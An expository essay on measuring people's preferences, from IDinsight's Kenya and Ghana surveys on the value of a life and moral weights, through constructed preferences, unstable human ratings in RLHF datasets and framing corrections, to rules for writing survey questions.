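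In 2018, IDinsight tested questions in Kenya about the value of a life, and the answers depended heavily on how it asked. Its *High Level Results Summary* gives an implied value of $3,757 per life when people said what they would pay to escape certain death from an imaginary disease, and over $10 million when they chose between saving someone else's life and giving cash to poor households. People's access to money limited the first figure, while the second question drew absolute answers such as "No amount of money can be equated to life".

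### The two questions of 2019

From May to September 2019, IDinsight interviewed about 1,820 people in four regions of Kenya and Ghana. Their consumption averaged about $300 a year, and fewer than half could read and write. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording of the questions.

For the first type, people imagined a disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over the next ten years, and a vaccine or medicine that would lower this risk to 15 in 1,000. The interviewer asked how much they would "be prepared to spend today" and then, because few of them had savings, how much they would pay in small instalments over the ten years. Parents and other carers also answered for a child.

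For the second type, people decided on behalf of their community. In a sample question, they choose between Program A, which saves six young children and gives "$1,000 cash transfers to 5 families", and Program B, which saves five children and gives transfers to ten families. Someone who picks A values the sixth child's life above $5,000 in transfers. If a respondent never switched between lives and cash, the interviewer went on to more extreme offers, up to 10,000 transfers worth $10 million in total.

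GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) explains how IDinsight turned the answers into weights. People would pay $204 on average to reduce a young child's risk of death by 5 in 1,000. If 200 parents each paid this, they would spend about $40,800 and could expect one fewer death among their children. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. Doubling one person's consumption for a year costs about $286, so the weight is 40,763/286, or about 143. The choices between programmes implied $91,049 per young child, which gives a weight of 91,049/286, or about 318.

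| Source of the weights | Death of a child under 5 | Death of someone aged 5 or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| Payment for a lower risk | 143 | 118 |
| Choice between programmes | 318 | 167 |

People valued young children's lives above older people's under both methods, whereas GiveWell's staff had done the reverse, so this ranking doesn't depend on which of the two questions people answered. The size of the weights is much less certain. The standard error that Redfern and colleagues report for the choice between programmes implies a 95% interval from about $4,500 to $178,000 per life, or a weight from 16 to 620. The other method's weight of 143 lies well inside that range, so chance alone could explain the gap between the two methods.

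The second estimate is so imprecise because many people refused to trade. IDinsight modelled the choices with the formula

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(β₁L + β₂C))

where L is the number of extra lives A saves and C is the number of extra cash transfers it provides, which is negative if B provides more. The value of a life, measured in transfers, is β₁/β₂. If people choose the extra life however much cash is on offer, β₂ is close to zero and the ratio can be almost anything. About 38% of respondents did this, 24% in Kenya and 52% in Ghana. Another 8% always chose more cash, and 54% switched at some point. The estimate was about $14,500 per life for Kenya and $201,000 for Ghana, each with a standard error several times its own size.

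The same problem arose when people chose between saving lives at different ages. Many always saved the younger group, whatever the numbers, so the model gave people over 40 a negative value, as if saving them did harm. Nobody had argued for this in the interviews. Redfern and colleagues conclude that the figure reflects a strong preference for saving the young and should not be taken literally.

### Putting a price on a small risk

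Questions about payment rely on people understanding small risks. GiveWell reports that only 34% of respondents correctly said that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than one of 2 in 1,000, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. IDinsight's *Responses to GiveWell Questions* (2019) explains that people who can't do the maths tend to choose the wrong answer, probably because both numbers in "2 in 1,000" are bigger. After up to two explanations, 91.5% answered correctly.

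Redfern and colleagues' table instead lists the 34% for a question about three vaccines, and 84% for this one. GiveWell's version is more likely to be right, because 37% answered this question correctly in a 2018 pilot. In that year's online test, 70% of American respondents answered it correctly. The main estimates from the payment question excluded the roughly 38% of respondents who failed simpler checks, but people could be included without ranking these two risks correctly.

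The amounts people offered also showed scope insensitivity. IDinsight's *Beneficiary Preferences* (2018) describes a pilot with 94 people, who would pay $117 on average for a vaccine that lowered their risk of death by 1 in 1,000 and $254 for one that lowered it by 30 in 1,000. The elasticity of payment with respect to the risk reduction is

E = ln(254/117) / ln(30) ≈ 0.23

A proportional response would give 1. The smaller reduction implies $117,000 per life, a moral weight of about 409, while the larger implies about $8,500, a weight of 30. With so few people, the difference between $117 and $254 was not statistically significant.

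In the main survey, people who were first asked about a reduction of 5 in 1,000 offered $452 on average, and those first asked about 10 in 1,000 offered $668. (Redfern and colleagues adjust for local prices, so their dollar amounts are higher than GiveWell's.) The elasticity is 0.56, and the value per life is about a quarter lower for the larger reduction. Everyone then answered for the other reduction too, and when all the answers are included, the averages are $393 and $754 and the elasticity is 0.94. People can work out their second answer from their first, so the higher elasticity shows that they thought twice the protection was worth about twice as much, but their first amount may still have been arbitrary.

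### Hypothetical and socially desirable answers

The survey's answers may be subject to hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would do in an imagined choice and what they would do in a real one, because nobody in the survey paid for a vaccine or lost a cash transfer. GiveWell suspects that the survey's values may be too high because people in poor countries usually pay little for preventive medicine. The amounts do look large. A household that paid $204 over ten years for each member, or about $20 a year each, would spend 6% or 7% of its consumption on protection against a single disease.

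Real purchases are also an imperfect measure of people's values, since people may doubt that a medicine works or have no cash on the day. IDinsight had tried to infer values from demand for health products, but people relied on the usual market prices of familiar products and distrusted unfamiliar ones. Market prices affected the hypothetical answers too. Some respondents offered less for a child than for themselves because children's medicine is normally cheaper.

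Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A respondent may worry that an interviewer will think her callous if she chooses money over a child's life. Unlike hypothetical bias, social desirability bias can also distort real choices if somebody is watching.

The 2018 pilots suggest the form of the question can make this worse. In one version, 42 Kenyans chose between spending money on medicine for children and giving it to poor households, and 79% never chose the cash. In another, both programmes saved lives and gave out cash, in different amounts, and only 19% always chose the one that saved more lives. IDinsight thinks the first version made it too obvious that choosing cash meant letting a child die. But the versions also differed in other ways. Each child in the first faced only a 1 in 200 risk of death, which people seemed to overlook. In the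 second, people described how each programme would affect the community before they answered.

About 250 Americans answered similar questions online, with no interviewer present. Only 18% always chose lives in the direct version, compared with 30% in the version with mixed programmes. This fits IDinsight's explanation, but Americans may differ from Kenyans in other ways.

### The 2025 pilots

In January 2025, GiveWell gave IDinsight about $300,000 to look for better methods. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* (2025) gives the people who never switched as a main reason, because the weight depends heavily on how GiveWell treats them. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes interviews in Homa Bay, Kenya, followed by larger pilots in Machakos, Kenya, and Bahraich, India. IDinsight tried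 these remedies:

| Remedy | What happens | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Teach-back | The respondent explains the question in her own words | Misunderstanding |
| Certainty scale | She says how sure she is of her answer | Guesses that look like firm values |
| Cheap talk | The interviewer warns her that people often answer imaginary questions differently from real ones | Hypothetical bias |
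| Time to think | She considers the question before answering | Hasty answers |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | She answers, predicts other people's answers, and earns a reward if her own answer is more common than people predicted | Little reason to answer truthfully |
| Inferred valuation | She says what other people would pay, and can earn a reward | Wanting to look good |

The Bayesian Truth Serum relies on people's tendency to treat their own view as a sign of what others think. Suppose 40% of respondents say they would pay for a vaccine, but the average prediction was 25%. Those who said they would pay earn a reward because their answer was more common than predicted. Someone who really would pay tends to predict a higher share of payers than others do, so she has reason to think the honest answer will be the one that earns the reward. This is hard to explain to someone who has never taken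 a survey. Inferred valuation is simpler but, like other third-person questions, it elicits a forecast about other people.

None of this made people's preferences more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of respondents said they would not give up saving one more child for any number of additional cash transfers, close to the 24% in Kenya six years earlier. IDinsight concluded that its 2019 payment questions were still the best way to compare lives with consumption. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* adds that the agreement between the two years increased confidence in that method, and that the pilots ruled out the Bayesian Truth Serum for such settings.

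The agreement shows that the answers are stable, but people could have misread a question or tried to impress an interviewer both times, six years apart. The pilots could also have been too small to detect a modest improvement. GiveWell planned for 100 participants in each country. With a sample of that size, a share of 25% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the margin is larger for each group once IDinsight divides participants among several remedies.

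IDinsight also asked about outcomes other than death. Many respondents would not name any number of cash transfers that would make them prefer a cash programme to one that reduced anaemia in children. When the choice was between cash and access to family planning for a young woman, nearly everyone said no amount would be enough. For family planning, guiding people to picture the situation and then asking about payment held their attention better and looked more promising.

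### Two readings of a refusal

A respondent who turns down $10 million for one child's life may be reporting a lexical priority, in which any gain in lives outranks any amount of money. Or she may be giving a protest answer, which rejects something about the question instead of stating a value, perhaps because she doubts that the cash will reach the families. A sacred value, one that a person thinks nobody should exchange for money, can lead to either response. Li (2020), in *How we measured the value of a statistical life*, writes that many people feel lives are "sacred and priceless", although governments still have to make decisions such as where to set speed limits.

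People's explanations support both readings. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* reports two common arguments from 2019. The first was that every person could go on to achieve a great deal, which justifies a high value but not an unlimited one. The second was that no sum could justify giving up the chance to save a life, which does express a lexical priority. In 2025, many people again gave reasons of moral duty, but Redfern and colleagues found that some of those who never switched to cash were sceptical about how it would be distributed or used. In the last pilot of 2018, 21% had what IDinsight considered misconceptions about how families would spend the cash.

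Distrust of cash is probably not the main reason some people always choose lives over cash, at least among Americans. When IDinsight replaced the cash with support for schooling in its online test, 29% still always chose lives, compared with 30% when the alternative was cash.

The changes between formats are harder to reconcile with a lexical priority, a rule that puts lives before any amount of money. Someone following that rule should do so whether the question compares medicine with cash or two mixed programmes. The share of Kenyans who refused fell from 79% to 19%, so most of those who refused the direct question were not following it consistently. The 19% may have been, but they were only about eight of 42 people.

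The answers about anaemia and family planning also suggest that many people dislike choosing between a health benefit and money, whatever the benefit is. A priority for lives doesn't explain why someone would choose contraception over any amount of cash. They could give each health outcome its own absolute priority, but then they could not rank the outcomes against one another.

The payment question seems to provide further evidence, because the same respondents named limited sums for reducing their own risk of death. A person who put life before everything else would offer all she could afford. Some respondents did seem to do this, but the average offer left most of a family's budget for other things. Still, someone can accept risks for herself and believe that a community leader must never let a child die to give others money. The amount she would pay for her own safety cannot refute a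 moral rule about other people's lives.

Both kinds of refusal are therefore probably present, and the surveys do not show how common each is. An interviewer could learn more by asking a few follow-up questions:

- Do you believe that the families would get the money?
- Would you expect the money to prevent any deaths?
- Would you still refuse if the extra programme protected 1,000 children from a 1 in 1,000 risk, instead of saving one child for certain?
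- Is there anything other than money that you would accept in exchange, such as preventing many serious injuries?

The second question matters because someone who cares only about lives has a reason to want the cash if it would save some. Ten thousand very poor families would probably spend part of $10 million on food and medicine. If she expects this spending to prevent several deaths and still refuses, putting lives first does not fully explain her refusal.

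### What to do with the refusals

An analyst who needs an average must decide how to treat people who refuse to trade, and that decision can affect the average more than all the other answers do. For example, if 62% of respondents value a life at $30,000 on average and 38% refuse every offer up to $10 million, the average is $30,000 when the refusers are excluded and about $3.8 million when each is counted at $10 million.

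| Treatment of the refusals | Average value of a life | Moral weight |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | $30,000 | 105 |
| Count each as $1 million | $399,000 | 1,390 |
| Count each as $10 million | $3.8 million | 13,400 |

If the refusals express a lexical priority, none of these averages is right. No finite number represents the preferences of respondents who would not accept even a tiny risk of a death for any sum. Their preferences violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern condition that, for any outcome between the best and the worst, some gamble between those two is equally good. Counting these respondents at $10 million treats the survey's highest offer as their value, and dropping them leaves out the people who care most about saving lives.

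The analyst can report the median instead, which stays the same whether a refusal counts as $10 million or as infinite. This works in Kenya, where 24% refused, but not in Ghana, where 52% refused and the median respondent is therefore one of them. The analyst can also rank programmes twice, once by lives saved alone and once using the weights of the people who were willing to trade, and give each ranking influence in proportion to the number of people behind it. How much influence each group should have is a question of fairness that can't be settled statistically.

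If the refusals are protests, they don't show how the respondent values a life, so the analyst should leave them out of the estimate and report how many there were and why people refused. She should also check whether the people who refused differ from the rest, for instance in what they would pay for a lower risk. If they do, the remaining sample no longer represents the community. Fixing the question beforehand is better, either by explaining how the money will reach families or, if a choice between programmes offends nearly everyone, by asking about payment instead. When the analyst cannot tell whether refusals are protests or express the respondents' priorities, she should publish the results under both readings and see whether the funding decision changes.

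GiveWell did something similar in 2019, when it gave every death a weight of 100. It cited the survey and other arguments for giving health more weight, but chose a round number below all four of the survey's estimates. It then tried other plausible weights and found that they made little difference to its near-term funding plans. In 2020, it asked about 70 of its largest donors to compare deaths at different ages and used their answers to adjust the weights, but left the balance between lives and income about the same. The weights are now 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old and 12 for someone over 80.

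When GiveWell funded the 2025 pilots, it estimated a 70% chance that it would pay for a full follow-up survey. IDinsight later wrote that GiveWell was preparing to collect more data on these preferences. GiveWell's *Survey Delivery Units* (2026) describes contracts for $6 million to $20 million of field surveys over three years, but does not list a new preference survey among them.

In its work on raising incomes, GiveWell now assumes that saving a life is worth about 50 doublings of a person's yearly income, instead of its usual 100, according to its *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026). GiveWell says it does this because some donors, staff and people affected by its programmes value extra income more highly than its standard weights imply. It does not present the lower figure as a result of the pilots.

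## Whether a settled value exists before the question

Correcting an answer for loss aversion or anchoring makes sense only if the evaluator already had a value that the question distorted. Many psychologists doubt that people always have one. If an evaluator forms her view while she answers, two wordings can lead her to two different views, neither of which distorts an earlier one. The weights of 143 and 318 for a child's death from GiveWell's survey might then both be sincere answers, with no true weight for a correction to recover.

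People might report their values with some error, know them exactly, or create them in the act of answering. Slovic illustrates these three views with a joke about baseball umpires, borrowed from Tversky and Thaler. The first umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Psychologists call a preference that a person forms while answering, partly from cues in the question, a constructed preference. Slovic thinks the evidence on choices and prices fits the third umpire's view best.

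### The argument for constructed preferences

1. Someone who has a settled value and consults it gives the same answer to equivalent questions.
2. People often give different answers to equivalent questions.
3. So in those cases, they did not consult a settled value.

Random error, the simplest challenge to the first premise, can't explain a reversal as large as the one in the disease problem. Someone with a settled value can still misread a line or misplace a slider, but such mistakes mostly cancel out across many people.

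People might also have a settled value but report it with a systematic error. If the error were the same for everyone, the people with the highest values in one response mode would also have the highest in another. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, this barely held for stated values and values estimated from choices. The error could instead differ from person to person, but a researcher would struggle to tell that apart from people working out their values on the spot.

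Preference reversals could also occur if people had settled but circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Slovic describes a test in which people chose between each bet and a sum of money between the prices they had set for the two bets. Only 10% of the reversals came from circular preferences. The rest arose because people valued the bets differently when choosing than when pricing.

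The second premise fails when the questions are not equivalent. Someone who reads "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" may have settled values and be applying them to two different situations. This explains some framing effects, but not the gap that remained when DeKay used complete descriptions.

Even where both premises hold, the conclusion applies only to people whose answers would change with the wording. It implies that they did not consult a settled value, but they may still have one. For example, a respondent may have a firm view about risking lives and still follow the wording because that is easier than thinking the problem through.

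### Whether experience uncovers preferences

The economist Charles Plott, who had set out with David Grether to discredit preference reversals, later proposed that people do have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. On this view, beginners should be expected to give inconsistent answers. Some evidence supports this. According to Slovic, two teams of economists in the early 1990s eliminated reversals in experimental markets by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Reversals had persisted under milder treatments in earlier experiments, even when people could trade bets with one another or when the experimenters took money from anyone whose prices and choices conflicted.

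People can become consistent without discovering what they valued all along. A player might choose the safer of two bets but price it at 400 points and the riskier one at 550. After losing money a few times, she can become consistent by lowering her price for the riskier bet to 390 or by starting to choose the riskier bet, but these changes imply opposite preferences. If she is discovering a preference, she should arrive at the same one however the training begins.

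Few studies test this directly. In the experiment by Lenert and colleagues, repeating the test did not bring the two groups' health utilities closer together. But the volunteers received no feedback, so Plott could reply that they had nothing to learn from. His view is most plausible for things people buy or experience often. It is of little use for a choice between cataract surgery and hearing aids for strangers, because the evaluator never lives with the result.

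### Articulated and basic values

In a 1991 article, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff arranged the possible views along a range. At one end is the view that people have articulated values, meaning they have a ready answer to any question a researcher might ask. *Knowing What You Want* (2011), a reprint of a chapter by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, calls a similar assumption an "article of faith" among students of value. This assumption implies that a careful question measures existing values without influencing them.

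At the other end, people have only a few basic values and must derive their specific preferences from them. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that people must derive preferences this way because nobody can know what she wants in every possible situation. Most people are probably somewhere in between, depending on the subject. An evaluator may know that she prefers tea to coffee, and that she cares about suffering and independence, without having a settled view of how much sight is worth relative to hearing. She could form one by imagining each disability or by asking which one puts more people out of work. Both methods start from things she cares about, but the question can affect which one she uses.

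Slovic lists several shortcuts that people use to construct a preference. They start from a number and adjust it, rely on the most important feature, ignore small differences, or think of extra advantages for one option until the choice looks easy. In a 1975 experiment, people adjusted pairs of options, such as a fast typist and an accurate one, until they judged the two equally good. When they later had to choose between the matched options, they tended to take the one that was better on the more important feature rather than pick at random, presumably because this gave them a reason they could defend.

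Different ways of asking can bring different reasons to mind. In a 1993 study by Irwin and colleagues that Slovic describes, people considered an improvement in air quality and a better computer. They tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% did both. People can give nobler reasons for choosing clean air, but they are more used to seeing prices for computers. The participants may have sincerely valued both and still had no settled view of how they compared.

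### People with no view

Some people have nothing to construct an answer from, but answer anyway out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. The political scientist Philip Converse drew attention to non-attitudes in 1964, using interviews that asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, people's earlier answers poorly predicted their later ones.

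Converse concluded that many respondents were answering more or less at random when asked whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business. Answers four years apart were about as closely related as answers two years apart, and gradual changes of opinion would not produce this pattern. If everyone has a view on a yes-or-no question and one person in ten switches sides every two years, the correlation between answers is 0.8 after two years and 0.64 after four. If 20% of people have a fixed view and the other 80% toss a coin each time, the correlation is 0.2 after either interval.

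People whose answers change may still have a view. The political scientist Christopher Achen argued that vague questions could produce changing answers even among people with real opinions. People can also hold several conflicting considerations and answer based on whichever comes to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that researchers can measure. They want to distinguish this person from people who have no preference and from people whose answers depend on the wording or the order of the options.

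### Unstable ratings of AI systems

To make that separation, Ghafouri and colleagues sort the ratings that developers collect for RLHF into four categories.

| Category | What happened | Typical sign | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The evaluator had no view | Large swings on content that gives no reason for them | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | She formed a view while answering | Different ratings when different considerations stand out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
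| Measurement artifact | She misunderstood the task or did not read carefully | A high rating for an obvious failure | Fix the question or screen evaluators |
| Genuine preference | She expressed a real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | Similar ratings over time and across wordings | Use for training |

They applied these categories to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of conversations with chatbots. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, 136 pairs (20%) had ratings that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In an appendix, they applied the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool of pairs and got 55%, so the estimate depends heavily on which pairs are counted. Of the 136 pairs, 44 had the same request, answer and AI model, and the two ratings in each of these pairs differed by 35 points on average.

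They classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes. One evaluator, for example, gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate answer about whether people may bury a geocache. They classified 14 cases (32%) as constructed preferences. In one of these, an evaluator gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. She may have thought of the reply as balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases were measurement artifacts, such as a score of 47 for a chatbot that had only repeated the user's words. Only one was a genuine but unsettled preference.

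Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 about matters of opinion, values or creative tasks. They take this as support for their categories, but they had used the type of content to assign those categories. They had also decided that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, so an inconsistent rating of one was almost bound to count as a non-attitude. Because they looked only at ratings that differed by at least 15 points, the 57% is a share of the inconsistencies and doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

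Their evidence on wording comes from a second dataset. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people in the United States rate how harmful it would be for an AI system to help with each of 150 requests. The scale ran from 0, for a question about today's weather, to 100, for one about trafficking children. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests in this dataset and judged three of them to be equivalent:

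| Subject of both requests | Average ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated one of the reactor requests at 100 and the other at 0. The researchers attribute these gaps to constructed preferences, but the explanation may differ between pairs. Wording seems to have affected people's ratings of the reactor requests in a similar way, since the average changed by 15 points. For the app, the averages are almost the same, so the large individual differences must have gone in both directions about equally, which looks more like random error. Li and colleagues had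 each person rate each request only once, so nobody knows how much their ratings would have differed with the same wording.

The requests may also not be equivalent. One request about the app says the asker does not want to exploit the flaws, while the other asks for detailed steps. Li and colleagues had an AI system write 11 versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and allowed up to two of them into the dataset. Some of the similar requests may therefore be versions of the same original that were meant to differ in harm.

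In the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues decided that one request was more harmful. In 7.9% of cases, a person's ratings went the other way by more than 15 points, which the researchers interpret as a sign of non-attitudes. But one of these pairs is about household objects that people use to injure themselves, and only one of its requests includes a statement that the asker wants to avoid the risk. A rater who distrusts that statement could reasonably find the request that includes it more worrying. The researchers acknowledge that one person made all these judgments about the pairs. They also ran their own survey, with 15 people and two pairs of requests, and found a significant effect of wording for one pair.

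### Does filtering out inconsistent raters change the results?

The study's most striking claim is that removing the least consistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped the requests by theme and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / expected variance of the same number of her ratings picked at random

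The inconsistency score measures how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, not whether she rates the same thing the same way twice. Suppose a theme includes a question about the legal steps for buying a gun and a request for help selling guns illegally. A rater who gives them 5 and 95 is making a sensible distinction, but it raises her inconsistency score. Someone who rates everything in the theme at about 90 looks very consistent.

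The 18.6% also seems too high. In the simulation behind it, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority vote on whether its harm exceeded 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 (7.3%). The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150, so the reported figure appears to add the changes from two opposite filters. Removing the less consistent raters changes about 11% of verdicts, and some of those would probably have changed if the researchers had removed half the raters at random.

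One objection Ghafouri and colleagues answer is that a statistical model with a separate error term for each evaluator and item could account for the inconsistencies. They reply that no such model can distinguish an uninformative answer from one that is informative under a particular wording, and that developers should treat the two differently. Their reply is convincing in principle, but it requires better ways of distinguishing the two than the study had.

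Another objection is that people were not paying attention. The researchers reply that the inconsistencies vary with content and wording and remain among people who pass attention checks. But someone can pass a check and lose concentration later. Half of the raters in Li and colleagues' study finished all 150 ratings and about 60 other questions within 65 minutes, an average of less than 20 seconds per item.

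Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that the problem may be rare or may not affect the finished AI systems by noting that it occurs in widely used datasets, but they agree that its extent is unknown. They also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their evidence shows that some ratings are too unstable to count as anyone's values, but not what share of RLHF data has this problem or how much of the problem is due to missing preferences rather than careless answers.

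### What to infer when two wordings disagree

Suppose a researcher gives each evaluator one of two equivalent wordings at random. Of those given the first wording, 70% choose option A over option B, compared with 40% of those given the second. She may still learn something about what these people prefer.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious rule for judging what is better for a person. Roughly, A is better than B if she never chooses B when A is available. If she chooses A under one wording and B under the other, the rule does not rank them. Suppose she would pay up to $3 for a mug under one wording of the question and up to $7 under another. By this rule, the mug is worth at least $3 and at most $7 to her, but the rule does not determine whether it is worth $5.

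Under weak assumptions, the rule never ranks options in a circle. It also ranks as many options as any rule can without overruling people's choices. But each additional wording the researcher tries can only reduce the number of options it ranks. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow researchers to refine the rule, for example by ignoring choices people made under a misleading description.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, point out a practical difficulty. Researchers usually see each person choose under only one wording, so they cannot tell who would have been consistent. Goldin and Reck show that the researcher can still work out how many people would have been, and what they prefer, on four conditions:

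- The wording does not change which option a person prefers. (Choosing hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer is not a framing effect.)
- Chance decides who sees which wording.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both wordings prefers that option.
- The wordings push everyone in the same direction, if they push at all.

In the example, 40% choose A even under the wording that favours B. By the last condition, they would also choose A under the other wording. Similarly, the 30% who choose B under the wording that favours A would always choose B. The remaining 30% follow the wording. Among the consistent 70%, the share who prefer A is

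40 / (40 + 30) ≈ 57%

Averaging the two results would give 55%, which is closer to an even split because averaging puts half of the people who follow the wording on each side.

The researcher can say only that between 40% and 70% of the whole group prefer A, since the people who follow the wording might all prefer B or all prefer A. A has a majority if more than a third of those who follow the wording prefer it.

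The last condition matters a great deal. Some people may react against a wording, for instance because they dislike feeling pushed, and choose the opposite of what it favours. The same results of 70% and 40% are compatible with very different groups:

| Always choose A | Always choose B | Follow the wording | Defy the wording | Consistent people who prefer A | Everyone who might prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
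| 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 57% | 40–70% |
| 30% | 20% | 40% | 10% | 60% | 30–80% |
| 10% | 0% | 60% | 30% | 100% | 10–100% |

If a wording that favors one option can lead some people to choose the other, most people may prefer B even when a majority chooses A under both wordings. For example, if 65% choose A under one wording and 55% under the other, as few as 20% might prefer A.

### Whether consistent people are typical

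Generalizing from consistent people to everyone else is risky because consistency may be related to what people prefer. Goldin and Reck discuss two possible reasons. Education or experience might make people both less sensitive to wording and more likely to prefer A. People might also resist the wording only when they have a lot at stake. If those who prefer A tend to care strongly and those who prefer B hardly mind, the consistent group will contain a larger share of A supporters than the whole population does.

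They tested their method on a large American company's pension plan. Before April 1998, new employees had to sign up, and 49.1% did. The company then enrolled new employees automatically unless they opted out, and 85.9% were enrolled. If the default pushed everyone in the same direction, 63.2% of employees would have made the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of those preferred to be enrolled.

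Groups with more consistent employees also had more employees who preferred enrolment, so the consistent employees were probably not typical. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimated that 71% of the employees who followed the default preferred enrolment. When they assumed that people follow the default because they have little at stake, the estimate fell to 56%. The estimates for all employees were 75% and 69%, a clear majority for enrolment under both approaches. But without the assumption that the default pushed everyone in the same direction, the data show only that at least 35% preferred enrolment.

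A researcher can also learn more about preferences by changing how easily the wording sways people. Suppose she gives some evaluators extra time to think, and the results of 70% and 40% become 55% and 45%. Now 45% always choose A, 45% always choose B and 10% follow the wording. The consistent group has grown by 20 percentage points, but only five of those points are people who choose A. So a quarter of the people whom extra time made consistent prefer A, compared with 57% of those who were consistent without it. This inference assumes that extra time affects only how well people express their preferences. If people construct their preferences when asked, the extra time may have helped to create them.

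### The objection to an inner chooser

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a more general objection in 2016. They argue that many economists treat a person as a rational chooser inside an error-prone shell. These economists try to strip away the errors to find out what the inner chooser wants, a procedure known as preference purification. But psychology gives no reason to think that an inner chooser with consistent preferences exists. Suppose a customer wants cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and fruit when the fruit is at the front. Even with unlimited attention, knowledge and self-control, he might still want whichever dessert he sees first.

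The objection is strongest against claims about people whose answers follow the wording. Goldin and Reck estimate that 71% of the employees who followed the default preferred enrolment, but to do so they have to assume that each of these employees had a preference that did not depend on the default. For any who had no such preference, the estimate describes what they would want if they resembled other employees.

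The best reply is to make a weaker claim. In a later paper, Bernheim explains that the cautious rule defines welfare by people's choices rather than their underlying objectives. It therefore doesn't require an inner chooser, and it leaves options unranked when choices conflict. Goldin and Reck likewise accept that someone who thinks inconsistent people have no relevant preferences can use only the result for consistent people. In the example, the researcher would report that 40% choose A under both wordings, 30% choose B under both, and 30% have no preference that holds under both.

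This reply does not fully solve the problem. A third wording might sway some of the people who seemed consistent. The researcher also has to decide which features of a question are irrelevant, and the customer might reasonably say that the display is part of what makes cake appealing. That argument is easier to accept for a dessert than for a medical treatment whose success rate a doctor can state in two ways.

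If a decision has to cover the remaining 30% too, the researcher can help them form a view. Slovic cites a proposal by Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic that designers of environmental surveys should work like architects building a defensible value rather than archaeologists uncovering one. They would take respondents through each consequence and the trade-offs involved. The quality of the answer then depends on the quality of the process, and two careful processes may lead to different answers.

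It also gives the person asking more responsibility. The philosopher Douglas MacLean makes this point about informed consent in medicine. A doctor who explains the options and asks what the patient wants may help create the preference she then treats as the patient's own decision. MacLean offers no simple rule for avoiding undue influence, but he thinks the doctor should be aware of it and that she and the patient need a longer conversation than usual.

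## Testing a question and correcting for its wording

If people partly build their preferences while answering, question writers need rules for helping them do it well. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) offers a "building code" of such rules. It describes faults that can occur while people form a preference, suggests ways to reduce them, and adds that the code should depend on whether the answers will be used for prediction or design. For example, a shop predicting sales might ask customers to answer as quickly as they buy, while a health ministry designing a policy might want people to think harder than usual.

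A researcher can check a question in five steps, each of which misses some errors:

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Define the target | Missing amounts, unclear standards | Misreadings that the researcher did not foresee |
| Interview a few people | Misunderstood words, disbelief in the scenario | Rare misreadings, influences that people do not notice |
| Run a split-ballot test | Effects of wording, order and layout | A bias that all the versions share |
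| Repeat some items | Random error, missing views | Any error that people make both times |
| Show people their inconsistencies | Contradictions that they want to fix | Errors that are consistent with one another |

### Rewriting a poor question

Suppose a charity that funds both health and income programmes drafts the question "How important is preventing disease compared with raising incomes?" Some people will think of colds and others of cancer. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) quote a warning from Payne and colleagues that people "may try to solve the wrong problem". The draft question leaves each evaluator to define the problem, so the researcher should first decide which problem the charity needs solved.

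She starts with the amounts. Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, give guidelines for surveys that ask people to value public goods. They recommend describing the present situation, the change and what would bring it about, and they advise against undefined terms such as "high" and "low". The second draft reads:

> Each year, 1,000 of the 5,000 children in a district have a fever. Programme A would lower this number to 400. Programme B would raise the incomes of 300 families from $1,000 a year to $1,200. Which programme is more important?

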